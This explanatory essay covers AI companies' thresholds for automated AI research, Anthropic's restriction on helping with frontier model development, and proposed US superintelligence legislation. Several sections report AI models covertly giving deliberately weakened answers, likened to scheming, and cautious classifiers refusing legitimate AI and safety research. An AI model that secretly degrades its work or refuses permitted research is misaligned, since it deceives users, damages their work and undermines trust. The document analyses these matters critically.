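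When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, none of its models had reached the Critical threshold in any category. OpenAI later believed it had built an "automated research intern", which is more relevant to the High threshold. An intern who needs well-defined tasks is less capable than a mid-career engineer, but the threshold is based on the effect on researchers, and a researcher might gain as much from dozens of such interns as from one engineer.

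### Rules that change before they apply

Companies can also rewrite a threshold as they approach it. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again on 8 July, a week before the cutoff date for its August report on its models. There is no sign that the July change decided the report's result, since it excluded cases where overall progress is steady or slowing, and METR found that Anthropic's progress was speeding up.

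Mowshowitz takes such policies "seriously" but no longer literally. He expects a company whose model technically crosses a line without seeming dangerous to change the line or find a way to ignore it. He also expects a company to act if a model is plainly dangerous, even if it falls below the line. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about which models to release, but he would like them to honour a threshold even when they believe a case shouldn't count. The original idea was to agree on the response in advance, because a company in a hurry to release a model can easily find reasons why the rule doesn't apply.

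Some revision of these frameworks is unavoidable, since nobody knew in 2024 how automated research would look in 2026. OpenAI says it expects to update its framework before any of its models reaches Critical. In the current version, OpenAI promises a halt until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, so the length of any halt would depend on a standard it has not yet written.

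## Why would a plan for improving AI systems be treated as a safety matter?

The companies' thresholds for self-improvement mostly concern what a model does for its own developer. But a model sold to the public also answers people at other companies, and some of its answers could help them train a better model. Developers already treat instructions for biological weapons as an output class, a category of responses with its own safety rule. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 extends this treatment to help with building frontier models. The reason is less obvious than for weapons, because a plan for improving AI is only text and does nothing until somebody carries it out.

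### From a page of text to a more capable model

The argument for concern has four steps:

1. A good plan saves its reader a costly search.
2. As agents make plans cheaper to carry out, good plans become a larger share of what is scarce.
3. The plan may reach a developer with weaker safeguards.
4. That developer then builds a dangerous model sooner than it otherwise would, and everyone else has less time to prepare.

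Suppose a company has twenty ideas for cheaper training. Only one works, and each costs $50,000 to test. If the company tests them in random order, it needs an average of 10.5 tests to find the one that works, at a cost of $525,000. A plan that identifies the right idea cuts the average to one test. A plan that narrows the twenty down to five cuts it to three, and a list of ten of the ideas that have already failed cuts it to 5.5. But a plan that adds a twenty-first idea that sounds good but doesn't work raises the average to 11.

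Most plausible ideas are probably of this last kind. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two thought the main difficulty was validation, since AI systems can easily produce many ideas but have trouble telling the good ones from the bad. The gap between ideas and results in earlier experiments supports their view. However, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. A model that is good at this could write plans that save readers the search for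 ideas that work.

Better methods could greatly reduce the compute a developer needs. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute required to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If a company had plenty of chips but was a year behind on methods, learning all the missing methods would cut the compute it needs for a given model by five-sixths. Learning half a year's worth would cut it by about 60 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide to the possible reduction, because no single answer from a model contains that much of the field's progress and estimates of the yearly gain vary widely.

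Suppose a research project takes two weeks to choose and eighteen to carry out. Someone who is given a good plan saves the two weeks of choosing and can finish 11 per cent more projects a year. If AI agents cut the eighteen weeks to three, the same plan saves two weeks out of five and allows 67 per cent more projects. But if most of the eighteen weeks is spent waiting for chips, agents can't shorten the work much, and a good plan matters little more than before.

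This advantage may not last. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that most AI research now needs both experts and compute, but that compute alone will be enough once models can do the research. A developer with its own model of this kind wouldn't need anyone else's plans, but one that depended on a rival's model would need them more than ever, and what the rival allowed its model to write would matter a great deal.

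The third step comes from Anthropic's February risk report, which describes the risk of speeding up other developers who build equally risky systems without "commensurate safeguards". The report mentions several ways this could happen without anyone asking for a plan. Rivals can train on a model's outputs or study it to learn how to improve their own, and a successful product attracts more investment to the whole industry. Written plans add to the acceleration already under way, but it is hard to say how much.

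Anthropic also concedes that faster development might not make AI more dangerous overall. It would leave less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, and less time for governments to respond. But it might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, or bring very advanced AI while chips are still fairly scarce, which would limit how fast AI could advance afterwards. The first benefit depends on who speeds up. If a plan helps a careless developer catch up, it shortens the lead of more careful ones. The third step therefore requires judging which developers are careful, and a company is badly placed to judge this about its competitors.

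A plan that never leaves the company can also be a safety matter. If a model writes the plan for its own successor, the successor may inherit the model's errors or unwanted aims.

### When people write the roadmap

The same reasoning applies to what people write. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish cited both safety and commercial secrecy in defending Anthropic's redactions to METR's report. He wrote that revealing exactly what was behind the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

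METR's assessment covered what was speeding Anthropic up and what might hold it back. Although it wasn't a set of instructions, a rival could use that information much like the list of failed ideas in the example above. If a company learns that one of five lines of work produced most of a competitor's gains, it can move its staff and chips to that work even without knowing the details.

McCandlish calls the decision a trade-off and says that Anthropic is still weighing it. Outsiders can't tell how much safety influenced the decision, because publishing a passage that would help rivals go faster would also cost Anthropic money. McCandlish himself has a commercial interest as a co-founder and a safety interest as the company's responsible scaling officer.

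Anthropic doesn't treat all information about its training as a roadmap for improving AI systems. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan published figures on the pre-training loss of successive Claude models, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that the loss was almost the same for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, while their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. A competitor could infer that the gains came from later stages of training, but not what Anthropic did in those stages. These three models are also very old now. Anthropic may be more willing to publish its models' results than the methods it used to improve them.

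### How close is the comparison with biological weapons?

Instructions for a biological weapon, like a plan for improving AI systems, are only text. Someone using them would still have to complete a long process that requires skill and often fails, so Anthropic tests how far a model can help someone through the whole process instead of looking only at single answers.

Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold, partly because it seemed to give "specific, actionable information" that would save even experts a lot of time. It judged that the model fell short of the higher threshold, though less clearly than earlier models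 had. In September, Anthropic also placed Claude Fable 5.1 between the two thresholds.

One could divide AI research in the same way, into helping a novice repeat known work and replacing the people who discover new methods, though the first is less dangerous in AI than in biology. A known pathogen is as deadly as it ever was, while a novice who repeats AI work from two years ago gets a model weaker than those anyone can already download. A rule about plans for improving AI therefore needs to cover only methods that go beyond what is already public.

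Plans for improving AI systems and plans for chemical weapons have similar weaknesses. Experts who tested Mythos 5 on chemical weapons found that its first plans were too optimistic and that it presented made-up figures as confidently as figures it had looked up. Some of the attacks were plausible on paper but depended on untested physics and on scaling problems that the model couldn't solve. The experts also found the model more useful to people who already knew more. If the same is true of AI research, a plan would be most useful to experienced developers, who are also best able to work without one.

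Biology researchers can often publish a finding without the practical details that could help someone misuse it. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models let people with limited bioscience training perform at or above expert level, but it leaves out any such details. Withholding details is harder in AI research, where other researchers usually need the method to believe a result or build on it.

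Hardly anyone has a good reason to want step-by-step instructions for a weapon of mass destruction, but improving AI is a normal job. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of people relevant to frontier development. Many more do other kinds of AI research and publish much of it.

People have restricted scientific knowledge before. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives as examples the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA and the 2011 dispute over experiments with H5N1 bird flu. American law goes further with nuclear weapons, since it treats information about their design as classified from the start. But secrecy about bomb design gets in the way of little other work. Anthropic wrote in February that even in biology, blocking everything that could help a team of experts might hold back so much useful research that it wouldn't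 be worth it. A broad rule on plans to improve AI would hold back even more useful work.

The harm from such a plan is also much less direct. Somebody has to use it to train a model, the model has to have a dangerous ability, and somebody has to misuse the model or lose control of it. At each stage people can test the model, secure it or abandon it. But those people work for whoever received the plan, so a company that supplies it can't rely on them to do so.

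If a plan for improving AI systems does lead to harm, the harm could be much broader than that from instructions for a weapon. The instructions make one weapon easier to build, but a better training method may improve a model at everything, including biology and hacking. In 18 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, people said automated AI research would amplify all the other risks from AI. This is the best reason to be concerned about such plans, even though each one is far removed from any actual harm.

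### Six tests for a response

If a developer wants to leave ordinary explanations alone, it needs a way to recognise the few responses that could matter. Six tests seem useful:

- **Novelty:** does the response contain anything useful that the reader couldn't find in published work? Scher suggests that if companies kept their methods secret, outsiders might be several months behind the frontier.
- **Specificity:** does it give the settings, quantities and order of steps, or only the general idea?
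- **Evidence:** has anyone compared the method fairly with an alternative, and what was the result?
- **Scale:** does it work on frontier models or only on small ones? According to people in the industry whom Scher cites, many ideas do well in small experiments but poorly in large ones.
- **Readiness to run:** could an agent start work from it today, or would a team need months to fill in the gaps?
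- **Recipient:** does the reader have enough chips to use it, and what safeguards do they have for the models they build?

Here is how four sample responses would do:

| Test | Textbook account of training | List of untested ideas for cheaper training | Working code for a small model, with results | Tested recipe for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | None | Some | Usually little | High |
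| Specificity | Low to medium | Low | High | High |
| Evidence | Strong | None | Good, but only at small scale | Strong |
| Scale | Any | Unknown | A few chips | Thousands of chips |
| Readiness to run | Low | Low | High | High, with the right equipment |
| Importance of recipient | Very low | Low | Moderate | Very high |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because the textbook account has plenty of evidence behind it but gives the reader no more help than a library would. A response becomes a concern when it combines novelty, evidence and scale. Its specificity and readiness then determine how much time it saves, and what the developer should do about it depends on who receives it.

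A list of untested ideas for improving AI systems may be original, but without evidence it could just as easily lengthen the reader's search as shorten it. A developer could reasonably let a model give such lists to everyone, unless tests had shown that the model was good at predicting which of its own ideas would work.

The code for a small model is the hardest case. Most requests for it are probably harmless, and the code might be for a student's project or a safety experiment. But Scher reports that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a widely used AI chip, for around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Important methods can therefore start as small experiments. Many universities can obtain eight such chips, though, so a rule against everything at this scale would block a large part of academic research. It would make more sense to allow the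 code, and to look more closely if the same user then asks for help applying an unpublished method to a frontier model.

The tested recipe meets all of the criteria. Even without a safety rule, no company would knowingly give its own recipe to a competitor, but its model might work out something similar for a stranger. Instead of refusing everyone, a company could give trusted institutions monitored access to sensitive research, with identity checks and detailed records, as *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests. Anthropic does something similar in biology, giving vetted users access to capabilities it blocks for the public.

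These tests are difficult to automate. A classifier can analyze the response, but it usually can't determine whether a method works at scale or who is really asking. Testing for novelty is also a problem because companies keep the most valuable methods secret. If a classifier blocked only the methods its own company secretly uses, rivals could learn what they were by noticing what it blocked. A developer therefore has a good reason to block whole topics, even though this also stops a lot of harmless work.

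### Ideas are plentiful and chips are scarce

One objection is that a lack of chips holds developers back more than a lack of ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. These were the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both bring larger gains as developers use more compute, so growing budgets may have driven more of the measured progress than a steady supply of new ideas did.

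If that is right, a plan could be worth a lot, but only to someone with many chips. The second change can be summarized in a one-sentence rule about proportions, and a company that didn't know the rule would waste a good part of every large training run.

This also makes plans hard to keep secret. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are difficult to secure. In three of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers doubted that companies could keep their lead by holding models back, because staff change jobs, spies steal secrets and other people make the same discoveries. Companies with enough chips to use a frontier recipe also have good researchers of their own, so withholding a plan probably only delays them. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to improve safeguards.

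A rule about plans could still be useful if chips are the real bottleneck, though we should then expect less from it. Some people might prefer to restrict chips instead, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight limits on compute would dramatically slow algorithmic progress, and suggests combining them with other measures.

### Safety researchers need the same help

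A rule about plans could also slow the research that makes AI safer. Hyperdimensional, a blog whose author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, argues that every frontier company's safety strategy relies on increasingly capable AI. The companies use it to monitor agents, improve security and study how models work. The essay warns against policies that treat using AI to improve AI as unhealthy, and notes that some safety research also makes models more capable.

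*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) says of Anthropic's restriction that the border between frontier development and other AI research is very blurry, and that a lot of safety work is close to it. For example, an experiment that changes a model's training to make it more honest needs much the same code as one that tries to make it better at mathematics.

A classifier that screens requests about AI research could easily block more harmless responses than dangerous ones. Suppose a company receives a million such requests, and 100 of them would produce something of real use to a frontier developer. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would block 95 dangerous responses and about 10,000 harmless ones.

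A company that restricts outsiders can keep using the unrestricted model itself. Its own work on capabilities would continue at full speed, while safety researchers elsewhere would have less help unless it gave them special access. Some might accept this loss because a general slowdown could favour safety. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that AI may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. If so, withholding AI's help from everyone, including the company, would slow capabilities research more than safety research.

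### Who benefits from the restriction?

A company that keeps its model from helping competitors also protects its business. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* calls this a "pulling up of the ladder" that makes it harder for other companies, universities and open-source developers to catch up. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so the restriction enforces a commercial rule as well as a safety rule. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* acknowledges that restricting access concentrates power and that wider access might help people find countermeasures sooner.

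Researchers seem to expect commercial motives to influence whether companies keep models that can do AI research to themselves. When Field and colleagues asked about this, competitive advantage came up as a reason in 12 of the interviews, while security and the spread of dangerous abilities came up in only six.

Giving up revenue for the sake of safety is some evidence that a company takes the danger seriously. A restriction on competitors is much weaker evidence, because a company that cared nothing about safety might want the same restriction. The danger could still be real, but outsiders have good reason not to take the company's word for it.

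*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a procedure for such cases and warns that without one, an exception for dangerous information could become a cover for "selective opacity". A committee would decide on each restriction, with a named outside reviewer for the more serious claims. The committee would publish what kinds of material it withheld, who signed the decision and when it would reconsider. People could appeal its decisions.

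Anthropic's redactions of the METR report meet part of this standard. McCandlish gave the reasons publicly under his own name, and METR knew what the missing passages contained. But his statement gave no date for reconsidering the decision, and Infobae reports that Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public, which gave the final say over the redactions to the company that stood to benefit from them.

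## What happened when Anthropic restricted help with building frontier models?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a restriction on helping people build frontier models. Many AI researchers objected to the restriction and to Anthropic's plan to weaken some answers without telling users. The company dropped the secrecy within two days but kept the restriction.

### What Anthropic restricted, and why

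Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small number of vetted partners could use. To release the model to everyone, Anthropic added classifiers that detect risky requests. Its launch announcement listed three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A fourth area appeared only in section 1.5 of the system card. Anthropic has since rewritten that section, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes the original in full.

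The fourth area was "frontier LLM development", where LLM stands for large language model. Anthropic's three examples were pretraining pipelines, which prepare text and feed it to a model in the first phase of training; distributed training infrastructure, which spreads one training run over many chips; and the design of ML accelerators, which are chips built for machine learning. All three matter most to organisations that train very large models. It is unclear from the wording whether the category also covers a new training method tested only on a small model.

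Anthropic's first reason for the restriction was safety. It feared speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, a concern it had also raised in its February risk report, though it was uncertain how severe the risk was. The second reason was that its terms of service ban developing competing models, and a technical safeguard would enforce that ban even against people who ignore the terms.

These reasons apply to different developers. A competitor with excellent safeguards would break the terms but wouldn't be the careless developer Anthropic described. A careless government laboratory that sells nothing might not be a competitor. A classifier that uses only the request can't distinguish between these developers.

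Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large, however. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the restriction would have affected about 30 per cent of it. They probably sent much more than average, which would make the affected share lower, but an AI research group could still have run into the restriction every day.

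### Weaker answers without a notice

When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about biology or cybersecurity, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. Fable 5 would still answer requests about frontier LLM development, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the request or adjusting the model, without notifying the user.

Anthropic therefore disclosed the policy but not when it was applied. Readers of section 1.5 knew that an answer about distributed training might be deliberately worse, but couldn't find out whether a particular answer was.

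The safeguard was also hard to build. Anthropic reports in the card's model welfare section that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The version it launched did not increase apparent distress. The reasoning failures suggest that it is difficult to make a model worse at one kind of work without damaging its reasoning more generally.

### The reversal

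The backlash began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that it came from open-source researchers who already disliked Anthropic's closed policies and from AI safety experts who usually agree with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the policy "appalling". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use its visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, but described this policy as the damaging part.

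On 10 June, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible, and apologised. It published a fuller explanation the next day and revised the system card. Anthropic now sends flagged requests to an Opus model and tells the user. Developers who use the model through their own software get a refusal with a reason, and can choose to have another model answer automatically.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces part of Anthropic's explanation, which was that hidden safeguards can be narrower. A visible notice shows people roughly where the limit is, so the company has to make the safeguard broader to be safe, and it then catches more harmless requests. Anthropic had chosen a hidden safeguard because it could release one quickly with very few false alarms. It now called this "the wrong tradeoff" and warned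 of more false alarms while it improved the classifiers.

Anthropic gave no new traffic estimate in its statement or in the revised section 1.5, and the figure of 0.03 per cent applies only to the version that it withdrew. The revised section does make a more useful promise, which is that the classifiers should not affect "the vast majority of AI development or research". Anthropic had originally said that the safeguard would not affect the vast majority of coding work. That could have been true even if it affected all AI research, because most coding has nothing to do with AI research.

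A flagged user loses more on harder tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Anthropic reports scores of 95 per cent for Fable 5 and 88.6 for Opus 4.8. On the Diamond subset of FrontierCode, a much harder coding test, the scores are 29.3 and 13.4. A researcher with a routine problem may hardly notice the change of model, but one with a hard problem could lose most of the benefit of using Fable 5.

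Users had little time to try the new arrangement before they lost access to the model. On 12 June, the American government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that this followed a report about the cybersecurity safeguards, so it was unrelated to frontier LLM development.

### Where does frontier development end?

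The reversal did not resolve the objection that the category has no clear boundary. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, safety researchers tried to work out whether their projects would trigger the restriction, but hardly any could, and they became very reluctant to use Fable 5. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the restriction would affect people who develop AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

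Anthropic responds that the restriction targets a narrow kind of work. Neyshabur's examples seem to fall outside the category as written, because most medical AI projects don't involve building infrastructure for frontier language models. But a classifier has to judge from the request, and code that spreads a training run over many chips may look much the same whether the model is for reading scans or for competing with Claude. Anthropic's consumer terms don't help define the boundary either. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that one could read them as prohibiting almost any AI research or development.

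There is some evidence of false alarms. A commenter on the same essay reported that Opus 4.8 had taken over while he was checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The answer was good enough, he said, that he wouldn't have noticed the change without the notice. In Anthropic's run of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of realistic command-line tasks, 20.9 per cent of trials triggered a safety refusal. Anthropic doesn't separate the categories, so these may mostly have been cybersecurity refusals, but the result shows how often cautious classifiers can interrupt technical work.

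In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz argues that without the restrictions, Anthropic would have offered the public only Opus 4.8, not an unrestricted Fable 5, so a researcher who sometimes gets Opus 4.8 is no worse off than before. This is a good answer to people who complain of losing access, but it is less convincing for outside safety researchers, who are worse off relative to the people at Anthropic whose models they want to check. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, couldn't include Fable 5 in their study of how well agents do open-ended AI research.

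### Errors that look like ordinary mistakes

Under the original policy, a deliberately weakened answer would have looked like an ordinary failure of the model. Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to write code comparing a new training method with an existing one, and the model implements the new one badly. The researcher may conclude that the new method doesn't work and never learn that a safeguard was responsible. In a post reproduced by WinBuzzer (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that this could "silently damage all sorts of work", including his own.

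Hidden errors also make a safeguard harder to correct. People can't report a false alarm they don't know about, so Anthropic would have lost a source of information for improving the classifiers. It could also have widened the category without outsiders noticing. The only sign might have been a general decline in the quality of answers, which could have had many other causes.

The visible version fixes most of these problems. Users can report mistaken flags, and responses from another model are now labeled with that model's name. Users still have to trust that Anthropic has stopped using the hidden method, but they would need similar trust in any company that could alter its model's answers.

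Mowshowitz defends the company by arguing that every AI developer already inhibits some answers in ways users can't see, for instance by training models to avoid sexual or violent material. That is true, but outside tests have a good chance of finding a limit set in training, because it affects everyone who asks the same thing. A safeguard that switches on only for certain requests could make a model worse for a particular researcher without changing its benchmark scores.

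The original choice looks odd given Anthropic's own system card, which lists "undermining R&D within other high-resource AI developers" as one way a misaligned model could cause harm. With the hidden safeguard, Anthropic would have had its model do a limited version of this on purpose. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* compares the result to scheming, in which a model appears to help while pursuing another aim, except that here the aim would have been the company's. The comparison has limits, because Anthropic published the policy and the model would still have tried to give a useful answer. But a user who received a bad answer would have had no way to tell the safeguard from scheming.

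### How much trust did it cost?

The hidden safeguard would have affected very few requests, but far more people could have worried that it affected theirs. Mowshowitz thinks it is much worse for people to be suspicious about 3 per cent of requests than for Anthropic to openly send 0.3 per cent to a weaker model, even though 0.3 per cent is ten times Anthropic's estimate for the hidden safeguard. His numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning seems right. A hidden safeguard affects everyone who has reason to think it might apply to them, which includes anyone who gets an odd answer about machine learning.

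The way Anthropic disclosed the policy made the suspicion worse. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* notes that the statement was on page 13 of the 319-page system card. The launch announcement had told users they would be informed whenever one of the other safeguards changed the model, so anyone who read only the announcement would naturally have assumed that no safeguards were hidden. Goldman adds that developers had complained earlier in the year about unannounced changes that made Anthropic's coding tool worse.

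In Anthropic's favour, it disclosed the policy before anyone discovered it and backed down quickly. Mowshowitz gives the reversal an A+ but the explanation a B−, because he thinks Anthropic should have taken more responsibility for how the mistake happened. Others were less satisfied, including Willison, who welcomed the end of the secrecy but would prefer Anthropic to drop the whole category.

### Safety, competition or national security?

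Critics also suspected that Anthropic was protecting its business. The company had filed confidentially to go public just over a week before the release. Ball thought the policy might interest competition authorities, and that it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify behaving like monopolies.

In a thread quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, proposes that a company worried about self-improvement should stop using its best model for its own frontier research and let everyone else use it. Anthropic had done the opposite. Under Howard's proposal, he says, the frontier would by definition not advance, and the balance of power would become more even. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down himself, but he thinks a company that does should take this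 approach.

Howard's proposal would probably reduce the leader's advantage, but it wouldn't stop the frontier from advancing. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on some measure of ability and a rival's scores 90. With help from the leader's model, the rival might build one that scores 101, which would advance the frontier. The rival would then have to accept the same restriction, and so would every later leader. The proposal would also give the most help to developers who are behind, including any with poor safeguards, which Anthropic says it wants to avoid. Still, Howard is right that Anthropic's policy slows only other people.

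Mowshowitz accepts that the motive may be partly commercial, and he thinks a company may reasonably refuse to let customers use its product to build a rival one. But he criticises Anthropic for presenting the restriction so strongly as a matter of safety. A company that describes a commercial restriction as a safety measure makes people more doubtful about its other safety measures.

After the backlash, Anthropic added a third reason for the restriction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quotes a spokesperson who said that America and its allies have an advantage in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards keep adversaries from using Claude to erode it. This explains why chip design was among the original examples, but not why the restriction should also apply to an American university. One practical reason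 is that a company that can't reliably check its users' nationality can restrict a subject much more easily than it can block users from particular countries. This became clear on 12 June, when export controls obliged Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from the model, and it suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Mowshowitz also notices a tension between the restrictions and Anthropic's rating of the model. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers and had not doubled the pace of progress, so the model fell below the threshold for automated research. Yet Anthropic considered the same model capable enough to justify keeping competitors from using it for frontier development. The two judgements are compatible because they concern different levels of help. A model that saves an engineer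 a week on a training system could be valuable to a company that is a year behind, even if it does little to speed up the leader. But Anthropic has published a definition and some evidence for the automated research threshold, and it has published neither for the lower level at which it began restricting customers.

### What later Claude models do

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, gives frontier LLM development much less prominence. In the summary and introduction, Anthropic describes the additional safeguards in terms of biology and cybersecurity and does not mention frontier LLM development. The table of contents lists no section like the earlier one on new safeguards.

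The restriction itself has continued. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, lists "frontier_llm" among the reasons for a refusal. The guide covers Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and several Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, but doesn't specify which of them use this category. It does not list Claude Fable 5.2, so it doesn't show whether the restriction applies to that version.

The guide defines the category as requests that could help develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. It warns that harmless machine learning work can also trigger this category. The guide describes the biology and cybersecurity categories by their potential harm, but for this one it mentions only the commercial terms. That fits a commercial rule better than a safety rule, although one wouldn't expect a short guide for programmers to justify the rule fully.

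In the June version of the same guide, refusals that came before any output were free. Anthropic now charges for them in three categories, including this one, to discourage people from testing its safeguards at scale. It chose categories in which it had measured few false alarms as of September 2026. A researcher whose request is wrongly flagged may therefore pay for both the refusal and the other model's answer.

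A low volume of false alarms is some reassurance after the warnings in June, but a large share of the classifier's flags could still be wrong. If it flagged 300 requests in a million and half of those were harmless, there would be only 150 false alarms per million requests. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to calculate what share of flags are wrong.

The system card's introduction mentions special access for vetted biologists and, soon, cybersecurity specialists. It doesn't mention special access for AI researchers, although this would be the most direct way to help those who work on safety.

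### Do other developers have a similar rule?

Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that terms against building competing models are standard across the industry. Such terms let a company close an account or sue after it discovers a violation, but they don't stop the model from answering. Anthropic's classifiers on Fable 5 act before the answer arrives, and they also affect people who have broken no contract.

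Neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's published framework includes a rule of this kind. The safety case that Google DeepMind requires before release could include limits on what users can ask, but the framework doesn't prescribe any for AI research. Based on the published evidence, Anthropic is unusual in treating outsiders' requests for help with frontier development as a separate category, though other companies could be filtering such requests without having announced it.

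## What have governments and companies tried to limit?

Anthropic's restriction on frontier development binds only its own customers, and the company can drop it whenever it likes. Lawmakers have proposed rules that would bind every developer, while OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed part of their own work for a time. The main measures target different things:

| Measure | What it targets | Status in December 2026 |
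|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Models with certain abilities, including automating AI research, and very large training runs | In committee |
| Casar's "skinny bill" (US) | Recursive self-improvement | An idea for the next Congress |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (US) | Lack of government information | Proposed |
| EU code of practice | Developers' own assessment of risks, including those from automated research | In use by companies that signed it |
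| SB 53 (California) | Disclosure of safety plans and of risks from internal use | Law |
| Anthropic's pacing measures | The start of one training run, and the first use of new models in research | Voluntary |

### What the American bill would ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. Their one-page summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, uses a broader definition that includes any system that matches people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that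 someone could easily modify to do so. Some present models might already meet that standard.

The bill would also ban systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six such traits, beginning with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development, and including hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The ban would cover developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, even if a company used it only internally.

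The bill would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before building such a system and get approval before releasing it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order a dangerous system taken offline, and that some company decision-makers could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations.

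### Would it ban a coding agent?

Suppose a forty-person firm makes software that reads invoices. It trains a small model for this, and its engineers use a commercial coding agent to write the training code. The firm's model is far too small for the pause to apply, but the firm could still lose the coding agent under the ban on precursor traits.

If coding was 30 per cent of the work of improving the invoice model and the agent makes it five times as fast, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of about 1.3. It is hard to say whether that counts as "greatly". According to Reason, people could argue about whether even the doubled pace that METR reported at Anthropic counts, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

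A court might read "automate the process" to mean the whole process, from choosing ideas onwards, which no publicly known system can automate. That reading is harder to defend because the sponsors wrote in their press release that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw AI that frontier companies develop today.

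The word "capacity" is also a problem because the ban would depend on what the agent could do, so the same agent would be illegal even at a firm that used it only to build websites.

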